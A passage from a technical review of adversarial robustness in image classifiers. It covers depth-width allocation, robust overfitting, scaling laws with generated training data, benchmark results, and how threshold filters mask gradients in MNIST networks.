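Hanxun Huang and colleagues looked for a rule for scaling depth and width together but did not find one that worked. Shihua Huang and colleagues ran larger searches on CIFAR-10, training networks with 343 combinations of stage depths and 512 combinations of stage widths. Neither total depth nor total width correlated substantially with robust accuracy. How depth and width were divided among the stages mattered more. The best networks had blocks in the ratio 2:2:1 and widening factors in the ratio 2:2.5:1, so they too had a small last stage.

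They then fixed the amount of computation and traded width for depth. If Dᵢ is the number of blocks in stage i and Wᵢ its widening factor, the share given to depth is

$$r_D=\frac{\sum_i D_i}{\sum_i D_i+\sum_i W_i}.$$

Robust accuracy rose until this share, the number of blocks divided by the sum of the blocks and widening factors, reached about 0.7, then fell quickly. The resulting 7:3 rule is a ratio of blocks to widening factors, not of layers to channels. A WRN-34-10 has 15 blocks and widening factors that add up to 30, so its share is 0.33. At the smallest computing budget, the rule gives a network whose three stages have 14, 14 and 7 blocks and widening factors of 5, 7 and 3. This 74-layer network was more robust than a WRN-70-16, with a fourteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the computation.

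Peng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on ImageNet while keeping the parameter count at about 26 million. In *RobArch*, the best networks had more blocks in each successive stage until the last, which had very few. The best had 5, 8, 13 and 1 blocks, whereas a standard ResNet-50 has 3, 4, 6 and 3. In *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023), they divided the number of channels in each stage by the number of blocks and averaged this ratio over all stages but the last. The most robust networks had average ratios between 7.5 and 13.5.

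The two rules use different units, but one can apply the second ratio to all the designs:

| Network | Blocks per stage | Channels per stage | Average channels per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 5, 5, 5 | 160, 320, 640 | 48 |
| Hanxun Huang, best width | 5, 5, 5 | 160, 320, 256 | 48 |
| Hanxun Huang, best depth | 9, 7, 1 | 160, 320, 640 | 32 |
| Shihua Huang, smallest budget | 14, 14, 7 | 80, 224, 192 | 11 |
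| ResNet-50 | 3, 4, 6, 3 | 64, 128, 256, 512 | 32 |
| Peng, revised ResNet-50 | 5, 8, 13, 1 | 36, 72, 140, 270 | 9 |

The network from the 7:3 rule falls within the range found on ImageNet, although the two teams used different datasets and different kinds of block. The networks of Hanxun Huang and colleagues lie far outside that range, but the conflict is smaller than it seems because they never tried deep networks with narrow early stages. Their combined search kept the first two stages at ten times the standard width. They did find that narrow early stages do harm, but those stages had only five blocks. The 74-layer network has narrower early stages, but they contain about 14 million weights, more than the 10.9 million in the early stages of a WRN-34-10.

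All three teams favour a small last stage, but Peng and colleagues left that stage out of their ratio in *Robust Principles* because earlier work had already recommended shrinking it. *RobArch* is therefore their only separate evidence for a small last stage. The teams disagree about the earlier stages. The number of blocks falls from the first stage to the second in the 9-7-1 network, stays level under the 7:3 rule, and rises in the ImageNet designs. No experiment has compared these patterns on the same dataset with the same training, so the disagreement could come from the images, the blocks or the training method.

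### Depth apart from size, training and activation functions

In most comparisons, a deeper network also has more parameters. Peng and colleagues avoided this in *Robust Principles* by changing a ResNet-50 step by step while keeping its size almost constant. They trained each version three times on ImageNet and tested it with ten-step PGD at 4/255:

| Changes so far | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
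|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7 | 56.05% | 30.59% |
| New depths and widths | 25.8 | 57.85% | 33.87% |
| Wider first layer, later reduction in resolution | 25.9 | 58.00% | 34.90% |
| Squeeze-and-excitation | 26.2 | 60.22% | 36.43% |
| Smooth activation function | 26.2 | 62.02% | 39.65% |

Making the network deeper and narrower added 3.3 points without meaningfully increasing the number of parameters. Hanxun Huang and colleagues had tested their own rule on a ResNet-50 with the same kind of training and attack. They narrowed the last stage and widened the whole network to restore its size, which raised robust accuracy from 30.48% to 31.14%. A small last stage therefore probably explains only part of Peng and colleagues' gain.

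Training difficulty limits how deep networks can be. These ImageNet experiments used fast adversarial training, which attacks each training image with a single step. *RobArch* found that robustness improved as networks of fixed size became deeper and narrower, until training led to "catastrophic overfitting", where a network resists the one-step attack but loses its robustness to stronger ones. The best depth in these experiments may therefore be the greatest depth that fast training can handle. Shihua Huang and colleagues trained with ten-step attacks and still found a sharp decline beyond a depth share of 0.7, so one-step training cannot be the only cause. In a theoretical analysis of random perturbations, Zhu and colleagues proved that when training moves the weights only slightly, depth can improve or reduce average robustness, depending on how the starting weights are set.

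Peng and colleagues gained another 3.2 points in the table by replacing ReLU with SiLU, which multiplies its input x by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This added no parameters and helped almost as much as the new depths and widths. SiLU's slope changes gradually, whereas ReLU's jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. The smoother gradients may help both the attack and the weight updates during training. *Smooth Adversarial Training* reports that replacing ReLU seemed more effective than enlarging the network.

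But that advantage depends on the training settings. Shihua Huang and colleagues tuned the weight decay separately for each activation function and found that ReLU did better than smooth functions in most cases under their standard training settings. SiLU did better than ReLU on CIFAR-10 only with a longer schedule that also averaged the weights over time. Comparing a deep network that uses SiLU with a shallower one that uses ReLU therefore gives only weak evidence about the effect of depth.

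Studies also disagree about squeeze-and-excitation, which rescales each channel using a small subnetwork whose inputs are the averages of all channels. Shihua Huang and colleagues found that the standard version reduced robustness on CIFAR-10, and they had to add a connection around it. Peng and colleagues found that it helped on ImageNet. They attribute the difference to the size of the subnetwork, because larger ones gave better robustness in their tests.

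*NERO-Net* (2026) objects more broadly that studies relying on adversarial training make it difficult to isolate what the architecture contributes. This is a fair criticism of claims that a design is robust in itself, but it matters less for whether adversarially trained networks use their capacity, which concerns architecture and training together.

The gains from the combined changes in *Robust Principles* vary by setting. On ImageNet, with full PGD training, the changes raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack from 34.96% to 44.14%, above the 42.00% of a standard wide network with 127 million parameters. For a WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-10, the gain was 1.9 points with the original training data, 1.3 points with one million generated images added, and 0.4 points with 50 million added.

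## Is robustness now limited by parameters, by data or by compute?

On CIFAR-10, data has limited robustness more than parameters or compute have. Large networks learn to resist attacks on the 50,000 original training images but remain much weaker on new ones. Extra training images have raised robust accuracy more than extra parameters have, and they have also increased the benefit of using the largest networks. But larger networks and larger datasets both need more computation, and the gains shrink so quickly that scaling alone is unlikely to bring robust accuracy near 90%. No network can close the remaining gap entirely, because some attacked images no longer show their original class.

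### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, people often train large networks for as long as they can, because test accuracy usually keeps improving even after the network fits every training image. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that long adversarial training can reduce robust test accuracy. They trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with ten-step PGD at 8/255, dividing the learning rate by ten after 100 epochs and again after 150. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. Clean test accuracy rose slightly over the same period, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so it did not reveal the decline in robustness.

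This robust overfitting also occurred on other datasets:

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet figures are rough. Rice and colleagues continued training a network that other researchers had released, and its final accuracy varied by about nine points between epochs.

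Robust overfitting shows up only on new images, whereas stronger attacks reveal catastrophic overfitting even on the training images. A large network can protect each training image separately, as Bubeck and Sellke's construction does, without becoming robust on other images.

A large network does not have to reach this kind of solution. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved that infinitely many large networks can fit attacked training images almost perfectly and still be robust on new ones, if the classes are well separated and the data and perturbation budget meet certain conditions. The required size depends on how smooth the true rule is. Their proof constructs such networks but does not show that ordinary training finds them. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep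 Neural Networks*, attributes robust overfitting to networks memorising particular training patterns, and reports the same behaviour in ordinary and catastrophic overfitting.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images to decide when to stop training a ResNet-18, and came within 0.2 points of its best robust accuracy. Early stopping also changed how plain PGD training compared with some published improvements. Stopped at its best point, PGD training reached 57.7% robust accuracy under the attack used in the TRADES paper, which had reported 56.6% for TRADES. TRADES also overfitted when Rice and colleagues trained with it to the end. Comparisons of network size can mislead in the same way if one network is stopped near its peak and the other is not.

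### Do larger networks overfit more?

Rice and colleagues also trained 28-layer wide residual networks at widths of up to 20 times the standard number of channels. Networks of every width overfitted, but the wider ones did not perform worse. Increasing the width factor from 10 to 20 raised the best robust accuracy from 56.8% to 58.2% and the final robust accuracy from 48.6% to 51.2%. Like greater width, longer training let a network fit its training images more closely, but it lowered robust test accuracy.

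Among fully trained networks, robust accuracy rose with width, then dipped, and rose again beyond a width factor of about 5. Ordinary training produces a similar curve, called double descent, whose second rise usually begins once networks are large enough to fit all their training data. In these experiments, the second rise began well before the networks could fit all their attacked training images.

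Rice and colleagues then tried the usual remedies for overfitting on a ResNet-18, including penalizing large weights, hiding a square patch of each image, and blending pairs of images. None did better than early stopping. The only clear improvement came from adding 500,000 photographs from another collection, labeled by an ordinary classifier. This raised the best robust accuracy from 53.3% to 59.8%, above that of the WRN-28-20, which has about thirteen times as many parameters but was trained without the extra photographs.

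Extra computation cannot explain the gain from the added photographs. Each epoch with them took twice as much computation, but longer training on the original images lowered robust accuracy. The 59.8% is somewhat inflated, however, because Rice and colleagues picked the best epoch using the test set, and robust test accuracy fluctuated by almost ten points late in training.

### Extra photographs and generated images

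Later records on CIFAR-10 came from adding data and enlarging networks at the same time. The table gives RobustBench's scores for a budget of 8/255, as listed on 2 April 2026. The first four rows come from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020).

| Year | Network | Parameters (millions) | Added training data | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
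|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | WRN-34-20 | 185 | none | 85.64% | 56.86% |
| 2020 | WRN-70-16 | 267 | none | 85.29% | 57.20% |
| 2020 | WRN-28-10 | 36.5 | outside data | 89.48% | 62.80% |
| 2020 | WRN-70-16 | 267 | outside data | 91.10% | 65.88% |
| 2023 | WRN-28-10 | 36.5 | 20 million generated images | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 2023 | WRN-70-16 | 267 | 50 million generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
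| 2024 | WRN-82-8 | 79 | 300 million generated images | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| 2024 | WRN-94-16 | 366 | 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

In 2020, training on outside data raised the robust accuracy of the WRN-70-16 by 8.7 points. A WRN-28-10 trained with that data beat a WRN-70-16 trained without it by 5.6 points, using about a seventh of the parameters.

Outside photographs are limited, so researchers turned to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The two 2023 networks come from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), which used a newer diffusion model that produced more realistic images, and no outside datasets. If the generator learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set, its images contain no new information about the world. The images may still help by giving the classifier so many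 variations that it cannot protect each one separately.

The quality of the images seems to matter as well as their number. A WRN-28-10 from 2021, trained on 100 million images from an earlier generator, scored 63.44%, almost four points less than the network that Wang and colleagues trained on 20 million. The training methods also differed, so image quality may not explain the whole gap.

Diffusion models can do more for a classifier than supply images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains the classifier to align its internal outputs with those of a diffusion model, and reports consistent improvements across datasets and training settings.

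### Which networks lead the benchmarks?

The WRN-94-16 in the last row of the table still led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list on 2 April 2026, two years after its publication. The list had no entries from 2025 or 2026. The runner-up is the same network with an operation added after training. This operation raises accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to it lowers accuracy to 73.10%, below the original network's score. Croce and colleagues invite such attacks because a defence can be tailored to AutoAttack's fixed set of attacks.

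All ten leading entries on this list are wide residual networks, which are convolutional, or combinations that include one. The best vision transformer, a network that compares image patches with one another instead of relying mainly on sliding filters, dates from 2022 and scored 57.58%. It was not trained on hundreds of millions of generated images, so its low rank is weak evidence against transformers. On CIFAR-100, a WRN-70-16 that Wang and colleagues trained in 2023 still led RobustBench's list on 3 April 2026, with 42.66%.

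On ImageNet, the best AutoAttack scores were just under 60% in mid-2024, and convolutional networks have had more competition from other architectures. In 2023, Singh, Croce and Hein reported state-of-the-art ℓ∞ robustness after training both ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, and vision transformers. They also replaced the first step of each network, which cuts the image into patches, with a short series of convolutions. This change improved robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which they had not used in training.

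### A scaling law for robust accuracy

The 2023 and 2024 rows of the table change size and data together, so we cannot tell from them which matters more. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects with more than 230 training runs. They trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images, showing each network almost every image only once. They also varied the quality of the images, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when generated images are statistically closer to real ones.

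With N parameters, D training images and an FID of F, their fitted formula for the test loss is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}.$$

L is the TRADES loss. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third remains however large both become, but it is smaller for better images. A straight line converts the loss into robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

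$$\text{robust accuracy}\approx 1.2575-0.7496\,L.$$

Take a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters and 100 million training images from the best generator, which had an FID of 1.65. The three terms are 0.064, 0.109 and 0.561, which add up to a loss of about 0.733 and a robust accuracy of 70.8%. Removing the limits one at a time gives:

| Change to the example | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|
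| None | 70.8% |
| Unlimited parameters | 75.5% |
| Unlimited images of the same quality | 78.9% |
| Unlimited parameters and images | 83.7% |
| Unlimited parameters and perfect images | 89.8% |

For this network, having too few images lowers robustness more than having too few parameters, and imperfect images lower it by about six points even when there are enough of both. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the experiments, and AutoAttack scores tend to be about a point lower than PGD scores. But the formula is reasonably accurate within its range. It predicts 73.6% for a network of the same size and with the same number of training images as the WRN-94-16, which scored 73.71% under AutoAttack after training on a mixture of generated and original images.

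### Dividing computation between parameters and images

A training run takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations. Each update costs about nine times as much as in ordinary training, mainly because the attack takes ten steps. With a fixed amount of computation, a larger network therefore means fewer training images. Minimising the loss under this constraint gives

$$N^{*}\propto C^{0.48},\qquad D^{*}\propto C^{0.52},$$

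where C is the total number of operations. Parameters and images should therefore grow at about the same rate.

Training the WRN-70-16 in the example takes about 2.1 × 10²⁰ operations. For the same computation, the formula gives an optimum of about 90 million parameters and 290 million images. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters, using as much computation as Wang and colleagues used for their WRN-70-16. The smaller network had less than a third as many parameters as the larger one but scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, 0.9 points higher.

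The best way to divide compute (C) between network size and number of images depends on image quality. In a separate fit for the worst generator (FID 35.5), the best network size grew as C^0.73 and the number of images only as C^0.27. When additional images are poor, extra compute is better used to enlarge the network than to train on more of them. The finding that parameters and images should grow together therefore applies only to good images.

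More computation still helps, but the gains are small. When computation is divided optimally, multiplying it by ten removes about 24% of the loss that comes from limited parameters and images. For a network like the WRN-94-16, that is a gain of about 2.4 points. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy on attacked images would take around 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited data of perfect quality, while their own best network took about 1.4 × 10²¹. Better training methods or architectures could change this estimate, because the formula describes one method and one family of networks.

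### Attacked images that people also misread

The predicted ceiling of about 90% could reflect a weakness of the networks, or some attacked images could be impossible to classify correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people to classify the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network misclassified, and they were right about 64% of the time on average. If they had classified all the other attacked images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%.

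Bartoldson and colleagues also gave the images to GPT-4. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. In others, the attack had produced a convincing picture of the wrong class, so most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

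Some of the missing robust accuracy therefore does not come from unused capacity, and adding parameters could not recover it. The exact ceiling is less certain. All three people tested belonged to the research team, and the images came from attacks on one network, whereas attacks on less robust networks often change images in ways that people barely notice. The close match between human accuracy and the predicted ceiling could also be partly luck, since another version of the scaling formula has a minimum loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the ceiling to about 87%.

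### Do spare parameters become useful when data grow?

Adversarially trained convolutional networks do use their capacity, up to a point. The formula cannot settle whether parameters, data or compute now limits robustness, because it adds the effects of parameters and images. Going from a WRN-28-10 to a WRN-70-16 lowers the predicted loss by the same amount regardless of the number of images, which corresponds to a gain of 2.9 points.

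In this fit, Bartoldson and colleagues excluded networks with fewer than 100 million parameters that had trained on more than 10 million good images, because small networks did worse on large datasets than the formula predicted. Additional parameters therefore helped more when there were more images. But the effect was probably modest, since including these networks changed the fitted constants only slightly.

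Published networks allow a more direct check. In each row of the next table, both networks come from the same paper and were trained with the same kind of added data, so the main difference is size. The scores in the first row are from Shihua Huang and colleagues, and the others are from RobustBench.

| Year | Added training data | Smaller network | AutoAttack accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy, WRN-70-16 | Gain in points |
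|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | none | WRN-28-10 | 51.66% | 52.80% | 1.1 |
| 2022 | none | WRN-34-10 | 56.26% | 57.61% | 1.4 |
| 2020 | outside data | WRN-28-10 | 62.80% | 65.88% | 3.1 |
| 2021 | 1 million generated images | WRN-28-10 | 60.75% | 64.25% | 3.5 |
| 2022 | 1 million generated images | WRN-28-10 | 61.04% | 63.35% | 2.3 |
| 2021 | 100 million generated images | WRN-28-10 | 63.44% | 66.11% | 2.7 |

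Without added data, the WRN-70-16 gained little over networks with at most a fifth of its parameters, but with added data the gain was roughly twice as large or more. Doubling only the width also helped more with added data. In two papers from 2021 and 2024 that used no extra data, going from a WRN-34-10 to a WRN-34-20 added 0.8 points. In Wu and colleagues' experiments with unlabelled images, going from a WRN-28-10 to a WRN-28-20 added 1.8 points.

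Using 100 million generated images instead of one million did not further increase the benefit of a larger network. The two 2021 papers also trained a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters. The WRN-70-16 beat the ResNet-18 by 7.6 points with one million images and by 7.5 points with 100 million. However, the generators and training methods differed between the papers, which could have hidden a small effect.

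The first increase in model size seems to improve robustness even without extra data. In two 2022 papers that used no added data, a WRN-34-10 beat a ResNet-18 by 5.3 and 7.0 points. With generated images, moving from a ResNet-18 to a WRN-28-10 or WRN-34-10 added 3.9 to 4.8 points. Extra data therefore mostly increases the benefit of parameters beyond the first 40 million or so.

This comparison is weak because the rows with and without added data come from different papers, whose training methods may benefit differently from model size. *Uncovering the Limits* comes closest to a complete test, but its leaderboard entries don't include a WRN-28-10 trained without outside data. To measure the effect directly, one could train a WRN-28-10 and a WRN-70-16 with and without extra images, using early stopping and tuning the settings separately for each run.

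## What do findings inside the network change about a robustness claim?

Findings inside a network can suggest which attacks to try, but they rarely establish whether the network is robust. In the MNIST network with three live filters, the threshold filters protect against ℓ∞ attacks but also make gradient-based ℓ2 attacks fail. The network therefore looked robust in the ℓ2 norm until researchers succeeded with attacks that use no gradients, whereas its ℓ∞ robustness held up. Failed attacks have also distorted comparisons between large and small networks, although the clearest cases involve networks without adversarial training.

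### How a threshold filter misleads an attack

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, traced the ℓ2 problem to the first layer. In the secret contest network of Mądry and colleagues, the three live filters are approximately

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(0.6(x-0.3)\big),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1.34(x-0.3)\big),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(0.86(x-0.7)\big),$$

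where x is the brightness of a pixel. With a training budget of ε = 0.3, the thresholds lie at ε and 1 − ε. Schmidt and colleagues chose the same two thresholds when they built their fixed first layer, so the trained network had the channels it needed to subtract one from the other and remove the attack from black and white pixels.

An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3, where all three filters still output zero. An ℓ2 attacker can instead concentrate the budget on a few pixels. With a budget of 1.5 spread equally over n pixels, each pixel moves by 1.5/√n:

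| Pixels changed | Change to each | Output of the 1.34 filter at a black pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

An unaltered white pixel gives an output of 0.94, so changing nine pixels can add a faint stroke to a digit, and changing four can add a shorter, brighter one. Raising every pixel by 0.3 is a change of Euclidean length 8.4, more than five times the ℓ2 budget, yet the filters remove it wherever the image is black.

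To find the right nine pixels, a gradient attack relies on how the loss responds to each pixel. But the slope of all three filters is zero until the brightness passes 0.3, and most MNIST pixels are black. The other 29 filters have very small weights and may still produce a faint gradient, but that gradient contains no information about what happens beyond the threshold. A random start doesn't help much either, because it spreads the budget over hundreds of pixels and leaves nearly all of them far below 0.3.

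For an ℓ∞ attack, the gradient in the same flat region is not misleading. No permitted change can take a black pixel past the threshold, so raising black pixels has almost no effect. The same filter can therefore mask gradients for one norm and not for another.

Tramèr and Boneh confirmed this by plotting the loss around individual digits. The loss stayed low along the direction PGD had explored, but it was flat at first and then jumped along the direction a gradient-free attack had found.

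### One claim fell and the other stood

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, had exposed the weakness a year earlier by running many kinds of attack. They tested an ordinary network, another ordinary network whose input pixels they rounded to black or white, and the network that Mądry and colleagues had released. The table shows accuracy at budgets of 0.3 in the ℓ∞ norm, 1.5 in ℓ2 and 12 pixels in ℓ0. Under "All", an image counts as correct only if every attack in that norm fails on it.

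| Attack | Adversarially trained | Ordinary | Ordinary, rounded pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
| ℓ∞, all | 88% | 0% | 64% |
| ℓ2, many-step gradient attack | 88% | 13% | 11% |
| ℓ2, Boundary Attack | 37% | 21% | 84% |
| ℓ2, all | 35% | 8% | 3% |
| ℓ0, all | 0% | 19% | 38% |

The Boundary Attack uses only the network's predicted class. It starts from an image that the network misclassifies and moves it towards the original image while keeping it misclassified. Under this attack, the ℓ2 accuracy of the adversarially trained network fell from an apparent 88% to 37%. Mądry and colleagues had reported that the median ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool their network was larger than 5. Schott and colleagues found a median of 1.4, compared with 1.1 for the ordinary network.

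The ℓ∞ result of 88% closely matches the 89.3% in the original paper. Only the ℓ∞ claim was right, although both it and the ℓ2 claim concerned the same weights and originally rested on gradient attacks. At an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, the adversarially trained network still had some robustness, scoring 35% against the ordinary network's 8%. At a budget of 2, Tramèr and Boneh found almost no difference between two networks of their own. The one trained on ℓ∞ attacks scored 11.3%, and the ordinary one scored 8.5%.

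The ℓ0 results come mainly from the Pointwise Attack, which Schott and colleagues devised. It turns random pixels black or white until the network makes a mistake, then restores, one at a time, every pixel it can without correcting the mistake. Changing at most 4 pixels was enough to make the adversarially trained network misclassify half of the digits, compared with 9 for the ordinary network. Threshold filters that read one pixel at a time may contribute to this weakness, because each changed pixel has its full effect on the next layer. They cannot fully explain it, because the network with rounded pixels did better than the ordinary one, even though rounding also lets an attacker turn a black pixel fully white.

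Schott and colleagues also conclude that adversarial training performs "not much better than simple input binarization", their term for this rounding. Their accuracies at a budget of 0.3 do not support that, since the adversarially trained network scored 88% and the network with binarized inputs scored 64%. The median ℓ∞ perturbation needed to fool each network does support it, at 0.34 for both. The adversarially trained network thus lost at least 38 points of accuracy between budgets of 0.3 and 0.34, probably because an attacker with a budget just above 0.3 can push black pixels past the lower threshold of its filters and white pixels below the upper one.

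Comparing networks at a single budget can therefore mislead. Schott and colleagues built a classifier that learns a separate model of each digit's images and picks the digit whose model best explains the input. A version with rounded pixels scored 77% at a budget of 0.3, well behind the adversarially trained network, but at 0.35 it would have been far ahead.

### Networks trained against several norms

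Tramèr and Boneh trained networks with the same MNIST architecture against different attacks, then tested them with an ℓ2 budget of 2:

| Training attacks | PGD | Boundary Attack | All ℓ2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 31.0% | 8.5% |
| ℓ∞ | 78.1% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| ℓ2 | 74.7% | 81.7% | 71.8% |
| ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2, all of them | 77.7% | 64.6% | 58.3% |
| ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2, the worst one | 75.7% | 59.7% | 56.0% |

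The network trained on ℓ∞ attacks appeared to resist ℓ2 attacks better than the network trained on ℓ2 attacks when PGD was the only attack used. More computation would not have corrected this ranking, because the PGD attacks already used 100 steps and 40 restarts. PGD did work properly in the ℓ∞ norm, where it reduced the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy to 91.1%, while a gradient-free attack reduced it only to 98.5%.

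The table also shows that threshold filters would have given the ℓ2-trained network a lower loss under ℓ2 PGD, the loss it was trained to minimise. Training reached a solution with a higher loss that was much more robust, but this was luck and can't be relied on. When Tramèr and Boneh added ℓ∞ attacks to the training, the network learned threshold filters to resist them, and those filters also masked the gradients of the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Adversarial training with a strong gradient attack can therefore produce gradient masking even when nobody designs a defence to cause it.

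The two networks trained on all three norms kept 49.9% and 52.4% accuracy against an attacker who could choose the most effective norm for each image. If resisting one norm did not interfere with resisting another, a single network could have reached 71.8%, the lowest score among the three specialised networks when each was tested on its own norm.

Gradient masking explains only part of that shortfall, because for some data no classifier can resist attacks in two norms at once. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for two equally common classes, + and −. Suppose each example has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that usually matches the class, and 10,000 weak features, each shifted towards the class's sign by 0.02, with noise of standard deviation 1. The sum of the weak features is shifted by 200, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign also usually matches the class. An ℓ∞ attack of size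 0.04 reverses the shift in every weak feature but hardly changes the strong one. An ℓ1 attack of size 2 can reverse the strong feature but can change the sum by at most 2.

Under the ℓ∞ attack, a + example has a strong feature that points to + and weak features that point to −. A − example under the ℓ1 attack looks identical. No classifier can tell the two apart, so its accuracies under the two attacks add up to at most 100%, which always guessing the same class also achieves. Tramèr and Boneh caution that real images are far more complicated, but this simple case shows why an internal feature is robust only relative to a norm.

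The trade-off also appeared on CIFAR-10, without signs of gradient masking. Wide residual networks trained on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks reached 100% training accuracy, but the better one scored 61.1% on attacked test images, compared with the 66.2% possible without a trade-off. The networks had enough capacity to fit the attacked training images, so the problem was generalising to new ones.

A claim of robustness to norm-bounded perturbations also doesn't cover other changes to the image. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker choose between an ℓ∞ perturbation and a small rotation and shift of the digit. The accuracy of an MNIST network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks fell to 0.2%. Training on both kinds of attack raised it to 83.8%, but accuracy fell to 62.6% when the attacker combined part of each, for example half the rotation with half the ℓ∞ budget.

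### Are threshold filters a reliable warning sign?

Maini and colleagues, who found threshold filters in an ℓ∞-trained network but not in ones trained on ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks, also compared how the three networks withstood gradient-free attacks. These are their MNIST accuracies with an ℓ1 budget of 10:

| Training attack | Threshold filters | PGD | Pointwise Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | many | 61.8% | 5.3% |
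| ℓ2 | none | 51.1% | 83.3% |
| ℓ1 | none | 74.6% | 89.1% |

Only the network with threshold filters did worse under the gradient-free attack, as Tramèr and Boneh's account predicts. The three networks also differ in everything else that the training attack affects, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the filters cause the failure. The algebra of the filter greatly strengthens the case that they do.

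Maini and colleagues then tried a different way of training against all three norms. At each iteration, their attack computes one ℓ∞, one ℓ2 and one ℓ1 step from the current perturbation and takes whichever raises the loss most. The resulting network scored 58.4% against all attacks, compared with 42.1% for training on the worst of three separate attacks and 34.9% for training on all three. Changing the relative step sizes in the new method could reduce the number of threshold filters and improve accuracy under the Pointwise Attack, but it made almost no difference to either in the older methods.

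Some networks with more threshold filters resisted gradient-free attacks better than networks with fewer. Robustness presumably also depends on how the later layers use the thresholded channels. Counting threshold filters can therefore give a reason to run a gradient-free attack, but it cannot predict how well the network will resist it.

On photographs, using threshold filters as a sign of gradient masking can produce both false alarms and missed cases. Gavrikov and Keuper's survey found filters that apparently act as thresholds in almost all robust CIFAR networks. If such filters always masked gradients, gradient-free attacks should do better than PGD on these networks. But in CIFAR-10 experiments by Maini and colleagues, an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 had 16.5% accuracy under ℓ1 PGD and 49.6% under the gradient-free Pointwise Attack, so the gradient-free attack did worse. Maini and colleagues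 did not report this network's filters, but its first layer probably resembled those in the survey. Many pixels in a photograph are already above any given threshold and supply a useful gradient.

Conversely, a network trained against ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10 scored 69.1% against the kind of PGD attack used in its training, but only 7.9% against all the ℓ1 attacks combined. On MNIST, ℓ1 training had produced neither threshold filters nor a similar failure. Someone who inspected the MNIST network and therefore trusted the CIFAR-10 network's PGD score would have overestimated its robust accuracy by about 61 points.

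### How attack failures distort comparisons of size

Failed attacks distort a comparison between two networks most when they occur more often on one than on the other. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, identified three faults that cause this imbalance and corrected for each.

One fault arises when a network is very confident. If the score of the correct class exceeds that of its closest rival by a margin m, and the other classes hardly matter, the usual loss is

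$$\ln(1+e^{-m})\approx e^{-m}.$$

In one of Lee and Chandrakasan's CIFAR-10 networks, the average margin was 7.2 for images on which a one-step attack succeeded and 18.7 for those on which it failed. These margins correspond to losses of about 0.0007 and 0.000000007. When the loss is this small, rounding errors can make the gradient useless. Large weights alone can cause this by inflating the margin. They avoided the problem by calculating the gradient as if the runner-up were the correct class, which makes the loss large again.

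Another fault comes from ReLU and max pooling, the step that keeps the largest value in each square. The gradient describes the neurons that are active before the attack, but the attack can switch others on. In the same kind of network, a one-step attack of 8/255 switched about 8% of the ReLU neurons and 21% of the pooling choices. The remedy is to calculate the gradient through smooth approximations of both operations and test the result on the real network.

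An attack can also stop too early and make a network look more robust than it is. A WRN-28 trained with unusually strong weight decay scored 7.11% under a five-step attack, while one trained without weight decay scored 0.12%. After 100 steps, the first network had also fallen below 0.1%.

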